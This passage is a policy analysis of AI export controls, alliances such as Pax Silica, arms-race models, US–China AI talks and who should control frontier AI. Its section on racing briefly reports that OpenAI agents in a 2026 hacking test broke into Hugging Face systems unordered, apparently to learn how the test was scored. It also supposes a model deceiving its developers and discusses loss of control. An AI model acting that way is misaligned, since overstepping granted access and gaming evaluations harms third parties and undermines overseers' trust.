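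COCOM was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone. It worked as well as it did because its members all feared the Soviet army, traded little with the Soviet Union, and for years depended on American aid. A 1951 law allowed the United States to cut off aid to countries that sold strategic goods to the Soviet bloc.

Even so, members often disagreed. In 1957 Britain abandoned the stricter export list for China because it wanted the trade. Between 1982 and 1984 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine, which had lied on its licence application, sold a Soviet shipyard milling machines that could shape submarine propellers. Their computer controls came from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, although the Soviet navy had started making them quieter before then. Congress barred Toshiba Machine from the American market for three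 years, and Japan toughened its penalties.

The nearest precedent for the MATCH Act failed. In June 1982 President Reagan extended American law to European companies using American technology to build equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. The British, French, Italian and West German governments told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the sanctions in November. ASML would find it harder to defy Washington than the pipeline companies did, because its machines need American parts throughout their lives. But a government that feels coerced can still enforce a rule slowly or withhold what it knows about smugglers.

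COCOM closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement replaced it two years later. Wassenaar has 42 members, including Russia but not China. They agree on common control lists, but each government issues its own licences, and no member can veto another's sale. Members only have to report certain sales and refusals afterwards.

COCOM members had to agree unanimously to permit a sale, so a disagreement usually kept the embargo in place. Under Wassenaar, adding an item to the control lists requires unanimity, so a disagreement leaves new technology uncontrolled, and Russia has had strong reason to object since it invaded Ukraine. The United States and its allies have therefore begun issuing matching national controls on chips outside Wassenaar. Governments can adopt these faster, but each can also loosen its own without the others' consent.

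Reviving COCOM's veto for AI would require allies to accept much larger losses than they did during the Cold War. China is one of the biggest markets for almost every company in the table of chokepoints, whereas the Soviet Union was never an important customer for Western electronics.

### Pax Silica

The main new body is Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply of minerals, energy, chips and data centres for AI. Seven countries signed its declaration in December 2025: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026 it had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026).

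Pax Silica is mainly about supply. Its members discuss mines, factories and investment, and a planned project called Pax Pass would serve partners shipping AI goods through Panama, as The National's *At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives* (2026) reports. Over several years this work could weaken China's hold over rare earths, which has limited American chip controls more than any ally has. But Pax Silica is not an export-control body like COCOM. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) records that the Commission signed for the whole EU on 25 June, two days after Sjoerdsma was in Washington arguing against the MATCH Act. A country can evidently belong to Pax Silica and still oppose Washington's most important export request.

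### Amodei's coalition of democracies

In his October 2024 essay "Machines of Loving Grace", Dario Amodei proposed a more demanding form of coordination, which he called an "entente strategy". In the central passage, quoted by Transformer, a coalition of democracies uses AI to achieve "robust military superiority" and offers its benefits to more and more countries in exchange for their support in promoting democracy. The coalition would also secure its supply chain and deny adversaries chips and chipmaking tools. Amodei hoped that even the worst adversaries would eventually prefer the benefits to a contest they could not win.

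In June 2026 he gave a fuller version. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Members of his coalition would:

- share chips and chipmaking equipment freely with one another and deny them to adversaries;
- adopt compatible rules for testing dangerous models;
- share economic benefits, for example by approving AI-designed drugs in similar ways;
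- defend one another with AI, and against the AI of others;
- reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it at home.

The coalition would start with democracies and admit other countries once they met its standards. Ideally, the whole world would join. Each member would keep full authority over its own affairs.

Part of the appeal is that supplying members with chips and denying them to China reinforce each other. A country that wants chips has to join, and each country that joins is one fewer place where China could buy or rent them. Anthropic estimates that prompt action on chips and distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months, which would give the coalition something valuable to share.

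Amodei wants every member of the coalition to have safeguards like those he proposes for the United States, which include a ban on the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and an end to government purchases of bulk personal data from companies. He says current American law permits these purchases, so the United States would have to change its laws before it could join. V-Dem's finding that American checks on the executive fell sharply in 2025 also raises the question of what the coalition would do if its strongest member stopped qualifying. Amodei gives no procedure for this, and the other members could hardly expel the United States while they depend on it to design their chips.

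Current Affairs would instead test whether a state is aggressive. A coalition formed on that basis might reject its proposed leader for a different reason.

Amodei's promise of sovereignty also fits poorly with his support for the MATCH Act, which he calls "a good first step". The Act's final step is to impose American controls on an ally that has refused them. He could answer that a denial policy fails if even one seller is still willing to supply, as the immersion machines showed, so someone has to be able to enforce it. That is a fair argument for an American-led bloc, but such a bloc differs from coordination among sovereign states.

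Amodei wants coalition members to require tests of frontier models and to be able to block their release. The existing coalition is moving away from this approach to safety. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) reports that nearly three dozen countries have signed a separate declaration alongside Pax Silica, committing them to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI.

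Anthropic would gain commercially from much of this, and The Decoder notes in *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* that the company had filed a draft for a stock-market listing that same month. Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns for limits on AI, argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the plan is against America's own security interests, whatever one thinks of China, mainly because nobody yet knows how to control the systems the coalition would be hurrying to build.

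### Partners in the Gulf

The United Arab Emirates is an autocracy but also one of Washington's closest partners in AI. The data-centre campus planned for Abu Dhabi would eventually draw five gigawatts, about as much as five large nuclear reactors produce. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to the Emirati company G42 and the same number to Saudi Arabia's Humain. Each chip has a total processing performance (TPP) of 54,000, so a full shipment to either company would have more than 150 times the compute that a foreign data centre can now rent to Chinese companies without a licence.

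The November 2026 rule did not change this arrangement. Legal 500 notes that most advanced chips going to the Emirates still need a licence, but BIS presumes approval, and companies on an approved list need no licence.

CNAS (2025) observed that non-democratic countries with capital, spare energy and flexible rules were trying to build frontier-scale data centres quickly. That speed is their main attraction for companies. In the Carnegie Endowment's financial model, a one-year delay costs an American data centre more than a doubling of its electricity price would.

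Supporters add that the Gulf states would otherwise buy chips from China. That threat is weak while Huawei has few to export, but that may change. G42 also removed Chinese equipment and sold Chinese investments to satisfy Washington, which shows that the United States can win concessions by offering access to chips.

Amodei's worry that a host government could seize the data centres on its soil applies to the Emirates. They would lose their supply of new chips and technical support if they did so, which makes a seizure unlikely over a minor dispute. In a crisis, however, the chips already installed could run a stolen or open-weight model for years. Model weights are also harder to guard at a distance, and any company that serves customers from data centres in Abu Dhabi has to keep a copy there.

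A coalition could treat Gulf governments as customers and limit how much of its compute they host, but it could not easily admit them as members without abandoning its rule against repression. It would still be strongly tempted to admit them, and Anthropic has faced a similar temptation. In a memo to staff that Wired published in July 2025, Amodei said the company would seek investment from the Gulf even though this would probably enrich dictators.

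### Singapore and Malaysia

Singapore helped to found Pax Silica. Eleven months later BIS included it among the five countries it put under licence.

In the third quarter of 2024, customers billed in Singapore provided 22 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, but products shipped there accounted for less than 1 per cent, according to The Business Times' *Singapore can manage impact of US chip curbs on transhipments*. The gap gave grounds for suspicion, although most of it may be innocent, because many multinational companies pay their bills through Singapore. This practice still makes the chips hard to trace.

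Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that Singapore would facilitate American checks on companies there, but that "we are not here to implement or enforce the export controls of other countries". CNA's *Singapore prepared to facilitate US checks on how advanced chips are deployed* also reports that he welcomed a Chinese proposal to make 2027 a year of AI cooperation with South-east Asia. Amodei's coalition would eventually ask Singapore to choose between its two largest partners, which would be very hard for it to do.

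Singapore, which is on the American list, has complaints of its own. In CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*, the digital minister, Josephine Teo, says that her government began investigating Megaspeed in February 2025 and learned only around June that BIS was also interested. Investigators asked the American server maker Supermicro for help, got very little, and told American officials so.

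Malaysia's difficulty is its limited capacity to enforce chip controls. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that since July 2025 Malaysia has required permits for American AI chips leaving the country, but none for chips entering it, and that it does not make data centres disclose their users. People in the industry estimate that about half of its 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. In early December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, asked Washington for a list of chip buyers. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told parliament, according to The Business Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*.

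Malaysia's government says it will comply, and it has a lot to lose. Data centres and cloud projects made up more than a third of the investment the country approved in the first nine months of 2026. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* cites a worst-case estimate from the bank CIMB that the curbs could take 0.19 percentage points off growth in 2027. That is a small loss for a country growing at about 5 per cent, but local companies would bear most of it, because the rule largely exempts American-owned ones. A consultant quoted in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions* expects the rule to do more harm to telecoms companies, research institutes and anyone else who wants to own chips than to those who rent from an American cloud provider.

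The exemption makes sense for enforcement because American companies are easier to punish. But it also signals to these governments that the reliable way to have advanced AI is to rent it from Americans, a dependence many of them want to avoid.

### Models that only some allies can use

Companies now also withhold models. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before anyone else had a similar tool. Most of the partners it initially named were American companies. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra more widely in September but limited its most powerful hacking functions to a small group of testers.

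Access to such a model helps defenders a great deal. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview helped the makers of the Firefox browser fix more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Everyone who installs the update benefits, whatever country they are in. But Portugal's tax office or a Korean power company may run software that nobody outside the country has examined, and the Firefox fixes don't make that software safer.

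Open-weight models lag restricted ones by four to seven months on hacking, so an ally that gets a restricted model immediately has roughly that long to find its own weaknesses before hostile governments can download something comparable. If the ally waits six months for access, it may get no head start.

One reason to keep the list of users short is that the same model can attack as well as defend. Another is that each new user is a possible leak. Anthropic could reduce the risk by letting allied agencies use the model on its own servers, where it can watch for misuse without handing over the weights. Britain already has early access to some models because its AI Security Institute tests them, so an ally with something to offer can get it too. But most allies have no such institute, and the company decides, subject to any pressure from the American government. Amodei's coalition would share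 chips, tools and cyber defences, but he does not say in his essay whether members would receive the newest models.

Some writers conclude that the middle powers should build their own frontier models. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht sketches a joint project funded by several governments because none could afford it alone. Leicht accepts that some readers will take the sketch as proof that the project could never work. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* puts the EU's share of the world's AI compute at 5 per cent, a fifteenth of the American share. The Institute for Progress's estimate for China, whose laboratories face a similar gap, suggests that even if Europe devoted all its compute to one project, it might still produce models about a year behind the frontier. Those models would protect Europe against being cut off completely, but they would arrive too late to provide the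 early warning that Glasswing's partners had.

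## Whether racing to stay ahead makes the outcome worse

Export controls and alliances are ways to lengthen a lead, and premise 4 is that the harms of doing so do not outweigh the benefits. Many defenders go further and argue that a long lead makes AI safer as well as the leader stronger. Critics think that pursuing a lead is itself one of the main dangers.

### What a lead could buy

Suppose American companies are 12 months ahead of Chinese ones when their newest model begins deceiving its developers. They could stop for six months to find the cause and still be six months ahead. If they were only two months ahead, the same pause would put a Chinese company in front, and that company might not stop if its own model had the same problem.

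Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that a healthy lead would let the United States "cash in" part of it for work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend. Amodei similarly thinks that democracies cannot just stop building powerful AI, because autocracies would continue, but that denying autocracies chips for a few years would give democracies a buffer to build it more carefully. Anthropic estimates the available lead at 12 to 24 months, which suggests how large that buffer might be.

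For this to work, someone has to be able to give up some of the lead by slowing down. Several companies share the American lead over China, and they are often only weeks or months ahead of one another. If Anthropic stopped work for six months, OpenAI or Google would overtake it long before DeepSeek did. A national lead therefore improves safety only if the leading companies slow down together, by agreement or because the government makes them.

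The government also has to be willing to give up some of its lead for safety. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner assumed Washington would treat safety as an important goal, whereas the Trump administration has announced that it seeks global dominance in AI and has shown little concern for alignment. An administration that has told voters for years that the country must beat China would also find it awkward to explain why it was giving up half its lead.

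### War, lost control and lost democracy

Katzke and Futerman assume the strong form of premise 1 and argue that it makes racing self-defeating. They identify three dangers that a state would have to survive one after another.

The first danger is war. Aschenbrenner conceded that a rival would be strongly tempted to strike first. Katzke and Futerman think China might attack with hackers or conventional missiles and hope that the war stayed limited. They cite a war game in which players who fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, although players in a game face no real losses.

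They see only three ways for the United States to avoid this danger. Its rivals might not realise what superintelligence would mean, but then they would not be racing for it. The United States might hide the project, but a rival could notice the construction, the electricity use or the researchers' movements. Or China might expect to win the race itself, but only if the race were close, which would leave no time for safety. This argument is a direct reply to Aschenbrenner, since a lead long enough to be safe would also be long enough to provoke an attack.

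Rendall and colleagues are less sure that a rival would attack. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and neither Washington nor Beijing would lightly go to war with a nuclear power over something that looks harmless. They think the risk would rise sharply if one side's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also worry about miscalculation, because governments can count planes and missiles but not AI capability, so each side in a crisis might believe it would win.

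The second danger is losing control of the AI. A race leaves less time for safety research and draws money and people away from it. Katzke and Futerman add that methods that controlled weaker systems are most likely to fail during the sudden leap in capability needed for a decisive advantage. Those who expect such an advantage from winning therefore have the most reason to worry about losing control.

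Present systems give some grounds for concern. In July 2026, during a hacking test run by OpenAI, the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had ordered the attack, and METR, which investigated, concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. But OpenAI competes with other American companies, and ending the contest with China would not remove that competitive pressure.

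The third danger is to democracy. A system that could overpower foreign armies could also overpower everyone else in the country that built it. Whoever controlled it, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would be well placed to stage a coup. Katzke and Futerman expect racing to make this worse because the work would go ahead quickly, in secret and without public input. If they are right, premise 2 could hold when the race begins and fail by the time it ends. V-Dem found that checks on the American president weakened sharply in 2025, even without superintelligence, which makes this danger harder to dismiss.

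### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice*, by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman (2016), is the standard mathematical treatment of an AI race. Each team has an ability, c, and chooses a level of caution, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s finishes first, so more caution makes a team slower. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

Each team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not mind who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

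Suppose there are two teams, each knows how able the other is, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses caution s, the follower can win only by choosing a little less than s − Δ. Winning that way would be worth about s − Δ to the follower, while letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). Overtaking is better for the follower only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can afford caution of up to Δ/e, or 1 if that is smaller. The chance of disaster is then:

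| Enmity (e) | Lead of 0.1 | Lead of 0.3 | Lead of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 70% | 40% |
| 0.6 | 83% | 50% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 67% | 0% | 0% |

By this result, a longer lead makes the winner safer, as Aschenbrenner claims, and so does less enmity, as his critics would expect. But if a campaign to stay ahead doubles both the lead and the enmity, their ratio, Δ/e, stays the same and nobody is safer.

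In the model, adding more teams generally makes the outcome worse and, more surprisingly, so does information about the teams' abilities. If two teams have abilities spread evenly between 0 and 1 and enmity is at its maximum, the average chance of disaster is two-thirds when they know each other's ability and one-half when neither knows even its own. Teams that can see they are nearly level abandon almost all caution, while teams that are guessing have less reason to. The Manhattan Project is a partial counterexample, because not knowing how far the Germans had got made the Americans hurry.

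The model does not show that a government should try to increase its lead, because it fixes each team's ability before the race begins. Nobody can buy more chips, steal a rival's work or deny it supplies, and the teams cannot negotiate or go to war. The model also assumes that caution always slows a team down, although in practice some safety research also makes products more useful. Its percentages depend on arbitrary units, so they are not forecasts. The model is most useful for studying how the lead and enmity affect each other.

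### An example with invented numbers

The model treats all teams alike, but the argument about states assumes that some winners would be better than others. Let l be the chance that people lose control of AI, and q the chance that the restrained state comes first if they don't. Let R be the value of the world if the restrained state comes first, and U its value if the unrestrained state does. If losing control counts as 0, the expected value is:

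(1 − l)[q·R + (1 − q)·U]

The numbers that follow are invented. Suppose R is 1, q is 0.6 and l is 0.10 without racing, and that racing raises q to 0.9 but also raises l to 0.25.

- Without racing, the value is 0.9 × (0.6 + 0.4U), or 0.54 + 0.36U.
- With racing, it is 0.75 × (0.9 + 0.1U), or 0.675 + 0.075U.

Racing makes losing control two and a half times as likely, and it is the better choice only if U, the value of the rival's victory, is below about 0.47. It therefore makes sense for someone who thinks that victory would be nearly as bad as losing control, but not for someone who thinks it would be more than half as good as the alternative.

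Katzke and Futerman quote Arthur Compton, the physicist who feared in 1942 that Germany was ahead, as taking the extreme position that it was "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk the first atomic test igniting the atmosphere and ending humanity. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, in a passage quoted by Rendall and colleagues, fear that officials would instead accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. The choice depends heavily on how long the rival's rule would last, because a dictatorship that fell after a century, unlike human extinction, would leave most of the future open.

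The answer also changes if we alter one of the other numbers and leave the rest as they were:

| Change | Racing pays if U is below |
|---|---|
| None | 0.47 |
| Racing raises l only to 0.15 | 0.82 |
| Racing raises l to 0.40 | 0 |
| Racing raises q only to 0.7 | −0.11 |
| Racing lowers R to 0.8 | 0 |
| Racing lowers l to 0.05 | any value up to 1 |

A negative U means that the rival's victory would be worse than losing control. The last row represents Aschenbrenner's view that a longer lead reduces the danger, so racing makes sense whatever one thinks of the rival. The row in which R falls represents Katzke and Futerman's third danger, that haste and secrecy damage the democracy that wins. The row for q raises a problem for supporters of export controls, because delaying China by a few months may have little effect on who comes first, and a small effect would not justify a large increase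 in l. The formula also leaves out war, and including it would further weaken the case for racing.

### Whether China is racing for the same goal

American restraint might let China reach superintelligence first if China is already racing for it. But if China isn't racing, an American race might prompt it to start.

China's main policy documents set ambitious goals for AI but say little about superintelligence. The State Council's 2017 plan aimed to make China the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its August 2025 "AI Plus" policy is mainly about adoption, with targets of more than 70 per cent use of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. This is close to Jeffrey Ding's idea that countries gain power by spreading a technology through their economies. In April 2023 the Politburo did call for attention to developing "general artificial intelligence",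 but the Chinese phrase can also mean AI with many uses.

Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher quoted by Rendall and colleagues, concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues agree that China doesn't obviously talk or act as if it is trying to build it first, at least in public. They add that much of the lobbying comes from the American technology industry, which gains from a sense of emergency.

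Others conclude that China is pursuing AGI. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build AGI. Jacob Helberg, one of its members, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. William Hannas and colleagues at Georgetown University argue that China is also pursuing AGI by a route that relies less on large language models and more on AI that learns by operating in factories and cities. Chinese companies have been more explicit than their government. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has long described AGI as his aim, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

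Beijing's approach to buying chips is better evidence than any of these statements. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s because it was trying to build its own chips (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A government that thought superintelligence was a few years away and would decide the balance of power would hardly discourage its companies from buying the best chips available. By the same test, the American government has not consistently raced either, since it offered to sell China the H200s.

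China is competing hard in AI, but the public evidence does not show a crash programme to build superintelligence. A secret programme is possible, and China's leaders could change their minds quickly. Rendall and colleagues fear that talk of a race will itself lead them to do so.

### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

A government that distrusts its rival could threaten to sabotage any attempt to pull far ahead in AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed this in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then running Scale AI, which sold data to AI companies and the American military.

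Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a form of deterrence they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would begin by spying on the project. They could then have insiders quietly degrade its training runs, or hack its power supply and cooling systems. As a last resort, they could bomb the data centres. Since each side would know this, neither would attempt a breakthrough that the other found intolerable. Hendrycks and his co-authors think the great powers are already in this position, and want governments to make it more stable by setting out the steps of escalation in advance and building data centres away from cities.

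They therefore oppose an American Manhattan Project, which China would notice and have reason to attack. But they want the United States to compete by making more of its own chips and drones, and to keep dangerous AI from terrorists. Their strategy allows a state to be ahead as long as its lead does not threaten to become decisive.

Critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would work as nuclear deterrence does. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, argues that nuclear retaliation can deter an attacker even if only a few warheads get through. A saboteur has to do much more, because a company can repair its data centre or restart from a copy of the weights elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues also say it is unclear whether cyberattacks would stop a rival's programme, and that bombing would mean attacking a nuclear power.

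A state also has to know when its rival is about to cross the line, but AI systems could begin improving themselves inside a data centre with no change visible from outside. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that the line would have to be earlier and clearer than the one in the original proposal. But an earlier line would rule out more ordinary AI development, and both governments would be less willing to accept it.

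MAIM could still discourage an open rush to build superintelligence, because even a small chance of losing a data centre worth tens of billions of dollars would worry its owners. In a crisis, though, it would give each side a reason to strike early, because a state that suspected its rival of such a rush would have to act before it was sure.

### Whether rivals could trust each other

Katzke and Futerman prefer an agreement in which neither side develops superintelligence. Sceptics usually describe this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, in which each would prefer to hold back as long as the other does too. They illustrate it with these values, the first number in each pair being for the United States:

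| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| United States races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the United States thinks China will hold back with probability p, holding back is worth 10p to it. Racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better if p is more than one-ninth, or about 11 per cent. On this argument, an agreement could survive quite poor verification.

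The conclusion depends heavily on the value assigned to racing alone. They set it at 2 because they expect even the winner to face war, loss of control or the end of its democracy. If it were 9, the United States would need to be more than 50 per cent confident that China would hold back before doing so itself. If it were more than 10, the game would become a prisoner's dilemma. Aschenbrenner, who thinks a leader could use its time to make superintelligence safe, would probably set it that high. They and Aschenbrenner therefore disagree about how dangerous winning would be, which game theory cannot settle.

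Katzke and Futerman cite research by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who found that arms control is rare mainly because inspections good enough to catch cheating also reveal military secrets. Agreements work best when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military use from its civilian use, and when the technology is not integrated into the rest of the economy. AI in general meets neither condition. Katzke and Futerman thought in December 2024 that a superintelligence project would meet both, because it would need the largest data centres. Their argument is less convincing now that companies use their largest data centres to serve customers as well as to train models.

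### Amodei's proposal to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier". He wrote that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry, and he proposed three steps:

1. Outside evaluators should work inside the laboratories.
2. AI companies should coordinate how fast they advance.
3. Governments should cooperate globally.

Anthropic committed to the first step regardless of what others did. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it, and Elon Musk, who owns xAI, posted "Dario is right", the news agency ANI reported. President Trump said the only guardrail AI needed was a smart president.

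Amodei had always presented a lead as a chance to slow down, so the proposal is consistent with his case for one. It may seem contradictory because he had written in January, in a passage that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reproduced, that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me", and had described a general halt as unworkable. His second step also addresses the main weakness in his argument, because it would stop other American companies from overtaking one that slowed down. However, rivals that agree to slow down together may break American competition law, so they would probably need the government's approval.

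The third step is harder to reconcile with his other views. Amodei wants China to cooperate on the pace of AI development, but he also wants to cut off its supply of chips and chipmaking tools. An offer to slow down together once the United States is safely ahead would preserve a gap that China is trying to close. To Beijing, it would look much like Baruch's plan for the atomic bomb, which Stalin refused. Amodei could reply that China has a reason to cooperate even from behind, because it too would suffer if an American company lost control of its AI. That is true, but it also gives China a reason to ask for an end to the chip controls in return.

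Anthropic has an interest in a slower pace as well, since it is among the leaders and would keep its place. Even so, the first step could be useful beyond the United States. Evaluators inside a laboratory can see what its chips are doing, which satellite images cannot show. If Chinese companies accepted something similar, each government could check the other's promises about training.

### The US–China talks of 2026

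Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI at three meetings in 2026, the first in Beijing in May. Fudan University (2026) credited the Beijing meeting with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks between the two governments, but the American specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* considered the promise of the new channels for dialogue uncertain.

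At the second meeting, in Washington in late September, Xi urged safeguards on AI while Trump resisted new curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). They still agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents, and CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed it. The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, that would next meet by November. The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026) reports that China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, said the leaders had agreed to make good use of existing AI dialogues and to prevent misuse of the technology.

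Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would call for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. Such a channel needs no inspectors because it only lets governments talk, but it is useful only if the other side answers. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

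On 10 November Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing safety methods is probably the easiest form of cooperation for rivals, because neither wants the other to lose control of its AI. Rendall and colleagues give a Cold War precedent: the United States told the Soviet Union about the locks it used to prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

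Six days later Washington issued its new rule on rented chips, which took effect on 19 November, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), from Chinese state media, reported that China's foreign and commerce ministries had already objected to the rule. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported a warm meeting with no major breakthrough. The Chinese account included a promise of more cooperation on AI, and the American government had not yet published its own account.

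The most specific claim about Shenzhen came from Bessent in a television interview the next day. He said Trump and Xi had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions" in which AI plays a part. Later in the interview he said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first commitment would cover a single drone choosing a target, but the second might not.

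Chinese reports of the meeting were vaguer. *China's Xi says US should do 'right thing' on Taiwan* (The Straits Times, 2026) relays the account of the state news agency Xinhua, in which Xi calls for better coordination to keep AI under human control. The article does not mention military decisions. The military agreement may well exist, since Xi and President Biden publicly agreed in November 2024 that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. But the only source for its wording and scope is one American official.

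*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. It would be extremely hard to verify. An inspector who saw a soldier at a screen could not tell whether he was making a decision or approving whatever the machine proposed, as Israeli analysts reportedly did in 20 seconds. An army could also remove the human step in wartime by changing its software. Limits on large training runs would be easier to check, because such runs require buildings, electricity and thousands of chips, but none of these accounts of the talks mentions such limits.

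## Who should control frontier capability

Keeping frontier capability from an unrestrained state rules out some holders but doesn't settle which of the others should control it. An American company, the US government, a group of allied states and a United Nations agency would all keep it from the Chinese Communist Party, but each would give the power to different people.

| Holder | Who can give orders | Who can stop them | After a change of government |
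|---|---|---|---|
| Private companies under law | Executives | Courts, regulators, rival companies, staff who resign | The executives stay, but the new government can change the rules or punish companies it dislikes |
| A national government project | The head of government, through officials or officers | Courts, the legislature, people inside the project | The new leader inherits the whole project |
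| A joint project of several states | A board on which member states vote | Members with enough votes, or the state that hosts the machines | One member votes differently or withdraws |
| An international body | Its director and governing council | Member states acting together | Little changes unless a powerful member leaves |

The United States currently leaves frontier AI mostly to private companies. Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump White House on AI, proposed in 2025 that government-licensed private bodies should certify developers, and that certified developers should in return get protection from some lawsuits. Private control is attractive partly because several companies compete and none has an army. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends keeping frontier AI available to many parties, within and across countries, to prevent an extreme concentration of power. The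 best objection to private control is that nobody elected the executives. Competition also stops protecting the public if one company pulls far ahead, and a law can only restrain a company that is weaker than the state.

Aschenbrenner predicted in *Situational Awareness* that the US government would take over frontier AI development by 2027 or 2028, and he welcomed this. He thought leaving superintelligence to a start-up was like letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb. A government project could have better security and a chain of command that answers to Congress and the courts. The main objection is that the leading state may not stay restrained. The president who starts such a project doesn't choose who inherits it, and V-Dem's figures for 2025 show how far the checks on an American president can weaken in a year. A president who wants to misuse AI can simply give an order if the government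 controls it, but has to persuade or coerce the companies if several of them control it.

A joint project would keep any single government from holding that power. Leicht's sketch for the middle powers is one example. Researchers at Forethought, a British research group, have suggested copying Intelsat, the organisation that built the first worldwide network of communications satellites. The United States and its partners founded it in 1964. The Americans held about 61 per cent of the votes at first and later accepted a limit of 40 per cent. They had good reason to share, because a satellite link is useless without a ground station at the other end. A frontier model would be useful to the United States without partners, so it has the least reason to join, although its membership matters most. The government hosting the project's data centres could also seize them.

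OpenAI's leaders suggested in May 2023 that a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency would eventually have to inspect work on superintelligence. Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further that year, proposing that all the most advanced AI development be done in a single international laboratory and banned everywhere else. The difficulty is that a body strong enough to restrain the United States or China would be the most powerful institution in the world, and nobody outside it could correct its mistakes.

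### China's proposals

Xi Jinping announced a Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. It calls for every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI, whatever its size or political system, and it opposes forming exclusive groups or using technological monopolies to cut other countries off. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China offered to host in Shanghai. China wants the United Nations to have a central role and has promised to help developing countries build their own AI.

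This offer appeals to governments that American export rules treat as possible smugglers. It also suits China, since the chip controls would violate a rule against exclusive groups. But the proposals mainly cover access and common standards. They would not let any outsider give or block orders at a Chinese laboratory, where the Communist Party has the final say and cannot be voted out.

The American government has rejected international control more openly. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council in September 2025 that the United States opposed all efforts by international bodies to centralise control of AI. Both governments therefore want to keep their frontier systems under national control.

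### AI-enabled coups

Coup plotters, like dictators, need help from people who might refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could let a very small group do without this help, even in an established democracy. They describe three ways this could happen.

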